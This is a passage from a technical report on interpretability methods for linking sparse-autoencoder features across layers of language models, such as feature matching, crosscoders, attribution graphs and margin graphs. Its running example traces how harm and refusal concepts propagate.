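They also tried to skip a layer by encoding the activation at one layer, reordering the coefficients according to the match, and decoding them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but passing on the earlier layer's own reconstruction, with no matching, did at least as well. The test therefore mostly shows how little the residual stream changes over one layer.

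The failure in the early layers may be partly an artefact of the SAEs. The average number of active features per token was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5, but stayed between 69 and 83 from layer 6 to layer 24. If one SAE uses 141 features for a token and the next uses 59, a one-to-one match leaves at least 82 of the 141 without an active partner. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matches explained noticeably more of the variance in the next layer's activations.

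They also compared five levels of sparsity at layers 20 and 21. The variance explained was highest at about 70 active features. With fewer, the SAE leaves out too much of the activation, and with more than 100, matching all of them becomes harder. A break in a concept map can therefore come from the SAE's settings, even if the model represents the concept the same way on both sides.

### Feature flow

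Laptev and colleagues dropped the requirement that matches be one-to-one. They searched backwards from each feature and used the comparison described earlier to label it as carried over, transformed or new. If a feature has no close match in the previous residual stream or in the layer's own outputs, its origin remains unexplained.

The labels depend on thresholds that vary by layer. In a graph about particle physics, one feature at layer 7 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with a feature about dark matter in the previous residual stream. Laptev and colleagues call it a transformed feature, but it would count as new under a stricter threshold.

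They first tested whether matched features are active together. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets and picked five random tokens per sample. For each active feature, they checked which of its matched predecessors were also active. The cosine similarities generally agreed with these results. For example, features whose only active predecessor was in the MLP tended to have a high cosine similarity with that match and a low one with the match in the previous residual stream. Later layers seemed to carry over more features and create fewer.

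Features in the largest group had no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues suggest sporadic activations or matching errors as the cause. The same feature could also fall into different groups depending on the text and the token, so a fixed label such as "new at layer 12" describes its typical origin at best.

Next, they removed matched predecessors from the hidden state and checked whether the later feature switched off. They sampled features at layers 6, 12 and 18 on 35 texts. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity gives some information about what a feature depends on. In many cases, though, a feature with no active matched predecessor was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, which means the edges had missed some of its causes.

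Nearest-neighbour matching by cosine similarity also explained more variance between layers 14 and 15 than one-to-one assignment did. This suggests that requiring every feature to have a different match makes the matches worse.

Laptev and colleagues used a flow graph to help explain an odd steering result. Other researchers had found that strongly activating a layer-12 feature for mentions of London made the model write about fashion and design. The graph showed that the feature's matches in earlier layers were about fashion. A similar trace could show that a feature labelled "weapons" matches earlier features about something more specific, such as video games or military news.

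### Comparing contexts instead of vectors

Decoder vectors are harder to compare across distant layers, because their directions rotate. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the contexts that activate it most. They weight each context in proportion to the feature's activation there, and the weights add up to 1. To compare features from two layers, they describe all the contexts by their hidden states at one of those layers.

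The distance between two features is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}.$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $C_{pq}$ is the cost per unit. Suppose one feature has 60 per cent of its weight on a text about picking locks and 40 per cent on one about breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Another has half its weight on the same lock-picking text and half on one about stealing passwords. Half the weight can stay on the lock-picking text, and the rest must move to the password text. If the cost per unit of that move is 0.7 from the lock-picking text and 0.2 from the Wi-Fi text, the distance is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. After computing these distances, Cao and colleagues link each feature to its nearest neighbour, so features can again share a partner.

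They tested the method on 100 sampled feature pairs in each of six settings. A language model captioned each feature and judged whether matched features had similar captions. The table shows the percentage of matches it judged similar.

| SAEs | Layers | Optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
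| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Optimal transport has a large advantage only on Gemma, where the SAEs read the output of the MLP. That output contains what the layer adds, and a layer doesn't need to add a concept that is already in the stream. Decoder vectors in different layers are therefore less likely to be similar there than in the residual stream, for which Balagansky and colleagues designed their method. We can't tell from this experiment whether the larger advantage comes from the model or from the position of the SAEs.

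The judging may also favour optimal transport, because the captions describe the tokens that activate a feature and optimal transport matches features by those tokens. The three methods performed almost equally in a more functional test, in which Cao and colleagues replaced features at Gemma's layer 12 with their matches from layer 13 or vice versa. The model's cross-entropy loss was 2.74784 with optimal transport, 2.74774 with feature flow and 2.74781 with SAE Match.

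Better evidence comes from features for adding two digits. Cao and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all 100 sums, which shows, for instance, whether the feature responds only when the first number is 5. Volunteers who did not know which method had produced each match clearly preferred the matches from optimal transport. The matches were within a single layer, so the experiment supports the measure of similarity more than its use across layers.

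Cao and colleagues also prove that sampling errors can't change a match if the best candidate is closer than the second best by more than twice the largest error in the distances. Researchers can use this margin to flag uncertain edges. A match that meets the condition may still pair features with different meanings, since nearest-neighbour matching returns a partner even when no good one exists.

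### One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on several layers at once. A crosscoder does this with a separate encoder and decoder for each layer $l$ but a single set of coefficients $z$:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l}\, x_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l}\, z + b_l.$$

Feature 412 now has a decoder vector at every layer, and these vectors are linked by construction. Their directions can change from layer to layer, and their lengths show how strongly the feature contributes at each one.

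A crosscoder gives each feature one coefficient for all layers on a given input, so the feature's relative strength across layers can't vary between inputs. Suppose one jailbreak leaves the harm concept intact throughout the model and another suppresses it after layer 15. A single crosscoder feature can't represent both cases. The crosscoder would need a second feature for the late layers, and the researcher would again have to work out that both features represent the same concept.

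Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* that a crosscoder for $L$ layers has about $L$ times as many parameters as an ordinary SAE. Their alternative, RouteSAE, uses one encoder and one decoder for all layers. A small router adds up the activations from the layers and uses the sum to compute a probability for each layer. It then takes the activation from the layer with the highest probability, multiplies it by that probability, and sends it to the shared SAE.

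RouteSAE was trained on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features, it found 22.5 per cent more interpretable features than the baseline and scored 22.3 per cent higher on interpretability. GPT-4o also rated 100 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5. RouteSAE scored above 4.4 at every sparsity level, while the crosscoder scored about 3.9. A version that chose layers at random was also rated higher than the ordinary SAEs and the crosscoder, so part of the improvement comes from training on several layers.

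Shi and colleagues found only about 200 interpretable features in the crosscoder, compared with more than 4,000 in RouteSAE. The comparison may understate what crosscoders can do, because the researchers had to build their own from a published description and applied the same activation threshold to every method.

RouteSAE assumes that a feature has the same direction at every layer. This is doubtful for harm, because Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that self-harm directions rotated substantially between layers. If the direction changes enough, the shared dictionary will split the concept into several features. RouteSAE also reads only one layer per input, so it doesn't record how a concept develops from one layer to the next. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet optimised it to find features that span layers.

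### Edges from joint activity

Another way to link features is to run the model on many texts and see which features are active together. This works even if their directions are unrelated. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes a graph that joins features in adjacent layers by the correlation of their activations. Many features have near-duplicates in the next layer, probably because the residual stream passes them on, and some become more specialised.

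A single correlation can hide such specialisation. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, a weapons feature is active on 100, and a bomb-making feature in a later layer is active on 20 of those 100 and no others. The correlation between the two features is only about 0.45. The two conditional frequencies are more informative, since they show that the weapons feature is active on all of the bomb-making tokens and the bomb-making feature is active on a fifth of the weapons tokens.

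These edges depend on the choice of texts. In a dataset where every question about passwords is malicious, features for passwords and harm will be strongly linked. Two features can also correlate because an earlier feature drives both. In the ablation checks reported in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked features were often, but not always, causally connected.

Joint activity can also guide the training of an SAE. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, build a graph whose nodes are the individual coordinates of the hidden state at one layer, which they call neurons. They join two neurons if the cosine between their activities across prompts exceeds a threshold, and use this cosine as the weight $A_{uv}$. While training the SAE, they penalise each decoder vector $d$ by

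$$\sum_{(u,v)} A_{uv}\left(\frac{d_u}{\sqrt{\deg_u}} - \frac{d_v}{\sqrt{\deg_v}}\right)^2,$$

where $\deg_u$ is the sum of the weights at neuron $u$. The penalty is large when neurons that are usually active together have very different entries in the same feature. Yeon and colleagues hope that this keeps a distributed concept such as refusal from breaking up into many weakly related features. The graph doesn't link any concepts across layers.

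Yeon and colleagues (ICML 2026) use the resulting features to make Llama-3-8B refuse harmful requests. They measure success by the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Compared with an ordinary SAE in the same system, the graph penalty raised this difference from 58.8 to 78.9 points on JailbreakBench and from 57.3 to 74.1 on HarmBench. In a separate comparison, using no graph scored 53.6 and a random graph scored 60.1, while the graphs based on actual activity all scored above 80. The pattern of joint activity therefore seems to matter, in addition to the presence of a penalty.

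It is less clear how the penalty helps. The system also uses the SAE's coefficients to estimate the risk of each prompt, and returns a fixed refusal if the estimate is high enough. So some of the gain could come from better detection rather than better steering directions. Yeon and colleagues say their results do not identify the refusal circuitry.

### Why a learned arrow is not yet a cause

Correlations have no direction, but some algorithms can fit a directed graph to them. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, did this for 64 SAE features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. If $C$ is the matrix of feature activations, with one row per question, they choose the edge weights $W$ that minimise

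$$\|C - CW\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|W\|_1 + \lambda_2\big(\operatorname{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - 64\big).$$

The first term is the error in predicting each feature from its parents in the graph. The second penalises having many edges. The third is zero only if the graph has no cycles, because the matrix exponential adds up closed paths of every length. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

To test them, Meherab and colleagues compared 20 features that have many outgoing edges with 20 random ones. They set each feature to zero and computed the change in its neighbours. The average ratio of these changes between the two groups was 5.65, compared with 2.48 when they chose the features by activation strength instead.

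These interventions are made in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the prediction for feature $j$ by exactly $c_i W_{ij}$, so the test only measures weights the algorithm has just learned. Many of the random features had no outgoing edges, which makes their effect zero by definition and raises the ratio to its cap of 10. A high score shows that the selected features have strong edges in the graph, but not that those edges correspond to anything in GPT-2.

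The direction of an arrow is uncertain too, because it can depend on the scale of the features. Suppose two features have mean zero, a correlation of 0.6, and variances of 4 and 1. An arrow from the first to the second leaves an error of $4 + 0.64 = 4.64$, and the reverse arrow leaves $1 + 2.56 = 3.56$, so the algorithm would choose the reverse arrow if we ignore the sparsity penalty. If we rescale the first feature so that its variance is 0.25, the errors become 0.89 and 1.16, and the algorithm would choose the first arrow instead, even though the correlation is still 0.6.

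A more basic problem with arrows inside one layer is that, when GPT-2 processes a fixed prompt, changing one feature at layer 12 can't affect another, because the model computes all of the layer's activations from those at layer 11. An arrow between two layer 12 features could reflect a common cause in an earlier layer, or the SAE's rule that only 13 features can be active at once.

Using features from several layers would show which one comes first, but two features could still be correlated because of a common cause. For example, a feature for Wi-Fi passwords at layer 5 could activate both "network security" at layer 12 and "harmful request" at layer 17. The two later features would then be correlated even if removing "network security" had no effect on "harmful request". To draw a causal arrow between them, researchers need to change a feature in the model or estimate the effect of changing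 it, as they do for influence edges.

### Split, merged and newly computed concepts

Similarity edges work best when a concept changes little between layers. If "harmful request" at layer 12 splits into "fraud" and "weapons" at layer 17, one-to-one assignment can keep only one link and has to pair the other feature with something else. A backward search can find both links if each new direction is still close enough to the old one.

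When concepts merge, the backward search has the opposite problem. Suppose a later layer combines $n$ perpendicular directions equally into one feature. Its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. Keeping only the closest match loses all but one of the parents, and with more parents, even this match is more likely to fall below the threshold. A feature for unauthorised access might thus appear to come from "password" alone, although it also depends on information that the owner had not given permission.

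Some apparent splits and mergers come from the SAEs. The SAE at one layer may use a single feature for a concept that the next layer's SAE divides into five, even if the model represents the concept the same way at both layers. SAEs from different training runs on the same layer can differ in a similar way.

Similarity is least informative about newly computed concepts. An MLP can detect one direction and write a completely different one, so the feature it creates may not resemble any of the features that caused it. Feature flow can show which layer and component wrote the new feature, but not which concepts triggered it. The step from harm to refusal in the earlier Wi-Fi example would be such a case.

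## Measuring how one layer's concepts influence the next

The vectors for harm and refusal may point in unrelated directions, so a map needs influence edges to link the two concepts. Most estimates of influence come from derivatives, which measure how a small change in one layer's activations affects the next layer's activations.

### The Visual Concept Connectome

In an early example, Kowal and colleagues build each connectome from 50 pictures of one class, such as tow trucks, without needing a list of concepts in advance.

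The method first divides each picture into regions with similar activations, working from the last selected layer back to the first. The regions at one layer limit those at the layer before, so regions get smaller towards the input. It then cuts out each region, runs it through the model on a blank background, and averages its activations over all positions. K-means clustering groups similar regions from different pictures. Each cluster is a concept, and its centre is the vector for that concept's node.

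To compute an edge, they train a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier concept's regions from random images. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. Let $q$ be the centre of the later concept and $f$ the part of the model between the two layers. For each region of the later concept, with activation $x$ at the earlier layer, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\,v \cdot \nabla_x \|f(x) - q\|.$$

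A positive value means that adding more of the earlier concept brings the region closer to the later concept. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the explanation of positive scores requires it. The edge weight is the share of regions for which $S(x)$ is positive.

An edge weight of 0.9 means that the effect is positive in 90 per cent of regions. The weight doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny but consistently positive influence gets a weight of 1. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with different sets of random images and drop edges that are not statistically significant.

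They validated each step separately. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the average region grew from 4.2 per cent of the picture at the first of four layers to 47.9 per cent at the last, which fits with later units responding to larger parts of the picture. An older method that segments pictures by colour gave regions of about 2 per cent at every layer. To test the nodes, they weakened one random concept at each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions.

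The test of the edges averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class label. Concepts with stronger paths tended to have higher total class scores when the model received only their regions as input. This is the weakest of the three tests, because the total also depends on how many regions a concept has, and the test does not change an earlier concept to see whether the later one changes.

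The map can help locate an error. When ResNet50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues compared regions of the image with the concept maps for both classes. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. A similar comparison could show at which layer a harmless question about one's own Wi-Fi starts to resemble a request to break into someone else's.

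### An edge between two sparse autoencoders

SAEs make it possible to compute the influence between two features directly. Let feature $i$ at the earlier layer have direction $d_i$. Raising its coefficient by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta d_i$ to the activation $x$. If $f$ is the function that turns this activation into the next layer's, then

$$f(x + \delta d_i) \approx f(x) + \delta J d_i,$$

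where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The next SAE scores feature $j$ by taking the dot product of the new activation with an encoder vector $e_j$ and adding a constant. The score therefore changes by about $\delta\, e_j^\top J d_i$. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the influence per unit,

$$W_{ji} = e_j^\top J d_i, \qquad \text{or for all pairs} \qquad W = EJD.$$

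The rows of $E$ are the later encoder vectors, and the columns of $D$ are the earlier decoder vectors. Li uses this matrix to study how well such edges predict interventions.

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, $J = I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is the derivative of what the layer adds. If $A$ were zero, $W$ would be $ED$, which measures only how well the earlier directions line up with the later encoder vectors. Similarity edges come close to assuming that $A$ is zero.

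A case with two coordinates shows how wrong it can be. Suppose that

$$d = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jd = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer adds 0.9 times the first coordinate to the second, then sets the first to zero. Suppose two later features have encoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each feature's decoder vector equals its encoder vector.

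| Later feature | Cosine similarity with $d$ | Influence of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0.9 |

A similarity map would connect the earlier feature to the first later feature, even though the earlier feature has no effect on it. The influence edge connects the earlier feature to the perpendicular one instead. Reducing the earlier feature's coefficient from 2 to zero lowers the perpendicular feature's score by 1.8.

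The Jacobian depends on the activation, so every prompt and token position has its own $W$. For the public Pythia-70M SAEs, $W$ has over a billion entries, but only 16 earlier features are active at a position, so we need only 16 columns. We can compute each column by following one direction through the layer, without writing out the whole Jacobian. Li holds all other positions fixed, so these edges leave out any influence of one token on another.

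### Feature circuits

An influence on a later feature need not affect the model's reply. To find features that do, researchers choose a number $m$ that measures the output, such as the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure". They then multiply the influence edge by the derivative of $m$ with respect to the later feature's coefficient $z_j$. An earlier feature with coefficient $u_i$ contributes

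$$u_i\, W_{ji}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$

through feature $j$. Suppose "harmful request" has a coefficient of 3 and raises "refusal" by 0.6 per unit, and each unit of "refusal" adds 0.5 to $m$. This path then contributes $3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

A sparse feature circuit keeps only the features and edges with the largest estimated effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding and editing these circuits. The method builds on attribution patching, which uses derivatives to approximate activation patching. One set of derivatives can estimate the effects of many interventions, so researchers do not have to rerun the model for every feature.

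A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it can misestimate the effect of removing a feature, which may be a large change. If the refusal score has levelled off, slightly reducing the "harmful request" feature may have almost no effect, even though removing it completely would make the model comply. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the derivative at several points between the original coefficient and the new one, but they require more computation.

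### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The MLP causes much of this difficulty because its neurons can switch on or off as the input changes. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, a feature's direct effect on a later one passes only through the residual stream and attention. The link through the residual stream alone is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This product is the same for every prompt, except for the normalisation step. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activation gives that feature's contribution to the later one on a particular prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from such links.

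Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to cross-layer transcoders. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $l$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$. A concept that several layers use can now appear as one node instead of a chain of near-copies. This makes the graph simpler but its locations less precise. A harm feature at layer 12 might do most of its work at layer 20, since the layer number only shows where the feature reads.

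Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the best transcoder and tested the result on prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of these prompts, perhaps because small errors at each layer add up.

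To match the original model more closely, they build a separate replacement for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values from that run. At every layer and position, they also add the part of the MLP output that the transcoder misses, which becomes an error node in the graph. The replacement then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but it would do so even if the features were meaningless, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

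The graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, errors and possible output tokens. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ has the same structure as an entry of $EJD$, summed over the layers to which the feature writes. Here, though, the Jacobian treats attention weights, normalisation and MLP outputs as constants. The edge therefore measures only the direct effect, and any influence through other features appears as a path of several edges. A feature's score before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

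Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt that begins "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". Most of the graph consists of paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials. "National" has very little influence, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Similarly, if "without the password" makes the final token attend more to "neighbour's", the graph will show what attention copied but not why.

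Error nodes leave a different gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the transcoder fails to capture part of a harm representation, the graph may show an error node that strongly promotes refusal. We then know that something at that layer and position matters, but we can't trace it back to the words of the request.

About a hundred features are active at each token, so the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most affect the chosen output, directly or through other nodes. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes but reduce the share of behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually group similar features before interpreting it.

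Pruning also ties the graph to one output token. A feature that represents harm but hardly affects the first word of the reply may be pruned, so its absence isn't evidence that the model failed to recognise the request as harmful. Researchers have to intervene in the original model to test the edges that remain. When Ameisen and colleagues did so, the effects generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

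Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that lets others run such tests on open models. It computes the graphs and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs and has published replications by researchers from five organisations.

### Training features to predict the next layer

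The methods so far train features to reproduce activations or MLP outputs, then compute the edges between them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's features.

Their features are computed from the activation before a layer and predict the activation after it. In the first phase of training, up to 64 features may be active at a time, and they are trained only to predict the next activation. The second phase allows only 32 and proceeds from the last layer back to the first. At each step, the next layer's encoder, which is already trained and fixed, computes one set of features from the predicted activation and another from the real one. Training reduces the squared distance between the two sets. The last layer has no layer after it, so its features are trained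 to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

The decoder already writes into the next layer's activation space, so the edges need no separate Jacobian. They form the matrix

$$M = E_{\text{next}}\, D,$$

which is the same for every prompt. Kaneko and colleagues describe its entries as potential linear links, since $M$ ignores which features are active.

They tested the method on eight models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and measured the share of a feature's total link weight that goes to its five strongest successors. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 0.545 with their method, compared with 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.231 for ordinary SAEs. The comparison with SAEs is not quite fair, because an ordinary SAE's decoder reconstructs its own layer and $E_{\text{next}}D$ therefore leaves out everything the next layer does.

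A map can also concentrate its weight in a few strong links and still contain little information about the model. In one control, Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next layer's, without passing through the activation space. Averaged over the eight models, its five strongest links carried 0.766 of the weight, compared with 0.537 for the full method. But the direct map explained only 31 per cent of the variance in the next layer's feature scores, compared with 59 per cent for the full method and 32 per cent for assuming that the layer does nothing.

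Kaneko and colleagues also checked whether linked features have similar meanings. One language model described the features, and another judged the descriptions without knowing which method they came from. The second model found the same concept in 72 per cent of 50 linked pairs, compared with 48 per cent for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2 per cent for random pairs. This is encouraging for concepts that persist across layers, but a link from harm to refusal should join features with different meanings, so even a correct link would fail this test.

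In one chain in GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" continued from layer 14 to layer 17. Even in this chain, the strongest link accounted for only 27 to 31 per cent of the feature's weight at each step. The map shows the most likely continuation but omits most of the other links.

The method could have a particular problem with harm because it predicts the next layer's features from the activation at a single token position, while attention may bring in new information from other tokens. If information that a request is harmful first reaches the final token at layer 14, the layer 13 features at that position can't fully predict the resulting concept. Training might then favour concepts that are already present over those that attention has just brought in. Kaneko and colleagues do not test this, and they note that they have not yet traced the causes of a concept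 through every layer.

### When an intervention switches features on and off

The matrix $W$ predicts changes in encoder scores. A TopK SAE then keeps only the features with the $k$ highest scores, and a standard attribution graph treats this set of features as fixed.

Suppose $k = 1$ and two later features, A and B, have scores of 5.0 and 4.9. The SAE selects A, so the coefficients are 5.0 and 0. If removing an earlier feature lowers A's score by 0.2 and leaves B's unchanged, the new scores are 4.8 and 4.9, so the SAE selects B. The coefficients become 0 and 4.9, whereas the standard graph predicts 4.8 and 0. The graph correctly predicts the small change in A's score but misses nearly all of the change in the coefficients.

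Li measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M, a variant of it, or Pythia-160M. Setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in coefficients. Reducing a coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

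Li's solution, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every later feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the top $k$ again. Li measures the size of the prediction error relative to the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. When Li set one feature to zero between layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 with the standard graph to 0.121 with the margin graph. On Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.774 to 0.032.

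Much of the standard graph's error comes from the selection rule. The graph's median error was only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU SAEs, because a ReLU coefficient falls gradually to zero before its feature switches off. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, could cause similar errors because its coefficients drop abruptly to zero below a threshold. Li's main measurements don't include JumpReLU.

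If a jailbreak keeps a refusal feature just below the cutoff, that feature is inactive and has no node in a standard attribution graph. The graph therefore can't show which parts of the prompt are suppressing the feature, even though removing one of them might be enough to make the model refuse. The margin graph keeps the predicted scores of inactive features, which would at least show that the refusal feature was close to activating.

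The margin graph is sometimes less accurate than the standard graph. When Li removed all 16 active features from Pythia-70M at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670 and the standard graph's was 0.631. Rerunning the layer gives the exact answer and was faster than the margin graph at this scale. On a data-centre GPU, rerunning it for 48 interventions at one position took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. Testing edges directly makes more sense when only a few of them matter.

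### Better coefficients, worse outputs

More accurate coefficients should better predict what the model will do. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a model should score "the keys are" higher than "the keys is". For each intervention at layer 3, Li inserted the predicted coefficients into layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the difference between the two verb forms' scores (correct minus incorrect).

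Over 4,893 interventions, the mean absolute error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. The margin graph therefore did worse than predicting no change, even though its coefficients were more accurate.

The example with A and B shows how this can happen. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors $g_A$ and $g_B$, and suppose the intervention changes the activation from $5.0\,g_A + 4.9\,g_B$ to $4.8\,g_A + 4.9\,g_B$. The SAE can use only one feature, so before the intervention it represents $5.0\,g_A$ and leaves $4.9\,g_B$ in the reconstruction error. After the intervention, it represents $4.9\,g_B$ and leaves $4.8\,g_A$ in the error.

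Li's test replaces the coefficients but keeps the old reconstruction error. With the margin graph, the new activation is $4.9\,g_B + 4.9\,g_B = 9.8\,g_B$, which counts B twice and loses A. The standard graph gives $4.8\,g_A + 4.9\,g_B$, which is exactly right, even though its coefficients are wrong. The SAE divided the activation differently between its features and its error, while the model itself barely changed.

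Real SAEs show a milder version of this effect. In Li's TopK pairs, the features that entered or left represented a median change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. The reconstruction error has to change to cancel the excess. So a feature that appears in the map after an intervention does not necessarily mark a new step in the model's computation.

### Chaining edges across several layers

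A path from harm at layer 12 to refusal at layer 23 may cross many layers. Multiplying the edges along the path can give a result much less accurate than any single edge.

Consider three layers, with Jacobian $J_1$ from the first to the second and $J_2$ from the second to the third. The influence of the first layer's features on the third layer's scores is

$$E_3 J_2 J_1 D_1.$$

If we go through the second layer's features instead, we get

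$$E_3 J_2\,(D_2 P_2 E_2)\,J_1 D_1,$$

where $P_2$ keeps only the active features. The two are equal for every feature and score only if $D_2 P_2 E_2$ passes on everything the third layer's features can detect. In practice, it drops the change in the reconstruction error. In the example with A and B, the activation changes by a length of 0.2, but the decoded coefficients change by a length of about 7.0. A chain that selects again would pass on a change 35 times too large.

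Li compared the two approaches on layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M. When the chain went through the decoded features at layer 4, the median error at layer 5 was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even with the exact coefficients at layer 4, the chain had an error of 0.996. These chains were little or no better than predicting no change. When the calculation stayed in the residual stream until the last step, the error was 0.053.

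Kaneko and colleagues also found that errors grow when more layers go through sparse features. In GPT-2 Large, replacing one layer at a time changed the output probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.046 (0 means no change), and replacing every layer at once changed them by 0.083. This increase is much smaller than in Li's experiment, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem because a transcoder replaces only the MLP's output and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. So information can reach a distant feature without passing through a new set of features at every layer. But the error nodes stay fixed, so the graph still doesn't show how the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct would respond to an intervention.

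For a harm map, the safer choice is to compute the influence from layer 12 to layer 23 directly through the residual stream. This gives the combined effect of all intermediate steps but doesn't identify the concepts involved. Researchers can then use the edges between nearby layers to find candidate concepts, and test them by removing one at a time. If removing "access without consent" at layer 17 greatly reduces the effect of "password" on refusal, then "access without consent" is probably part of the path.

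Li's error rates may differ in the chat models this report covers, because Pythia-70M has only six layers and no refusal training, and the output test covers a single grammatical task with one pair of SAEs. The edges also depend on the SAE's training run, which Li examines separately. But the chaining problem comes from the part of the activation that the features leave out, so a larger model will also have it unless its features capture the relevant changes more completely.

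## Turning thousands of features into a readable map

Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features, even for a short prompt, and that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one graph by hand. Many of the features respond to punctuation or grammar, and several may represent nearly the same concept.

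Making such a graph readable takes four steps. For the request about the neighbour's Wi-Fi, a researcher would first filter out features that have little influence on the reply. They would then describe each remaining feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. Next, they would group features with similar roles, such as "login details" and "network password", into a supernode. Finally, they would merge the edges between features into edges between supernodes, for example by adding them up.

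Most of the judgement is in deciding how to group features into supernodes. Two features may both respond to "password", but one may promote a refusal and the other a set of instructions. If they share a supernode, their effects cancel and the supernode appears to do nothing.

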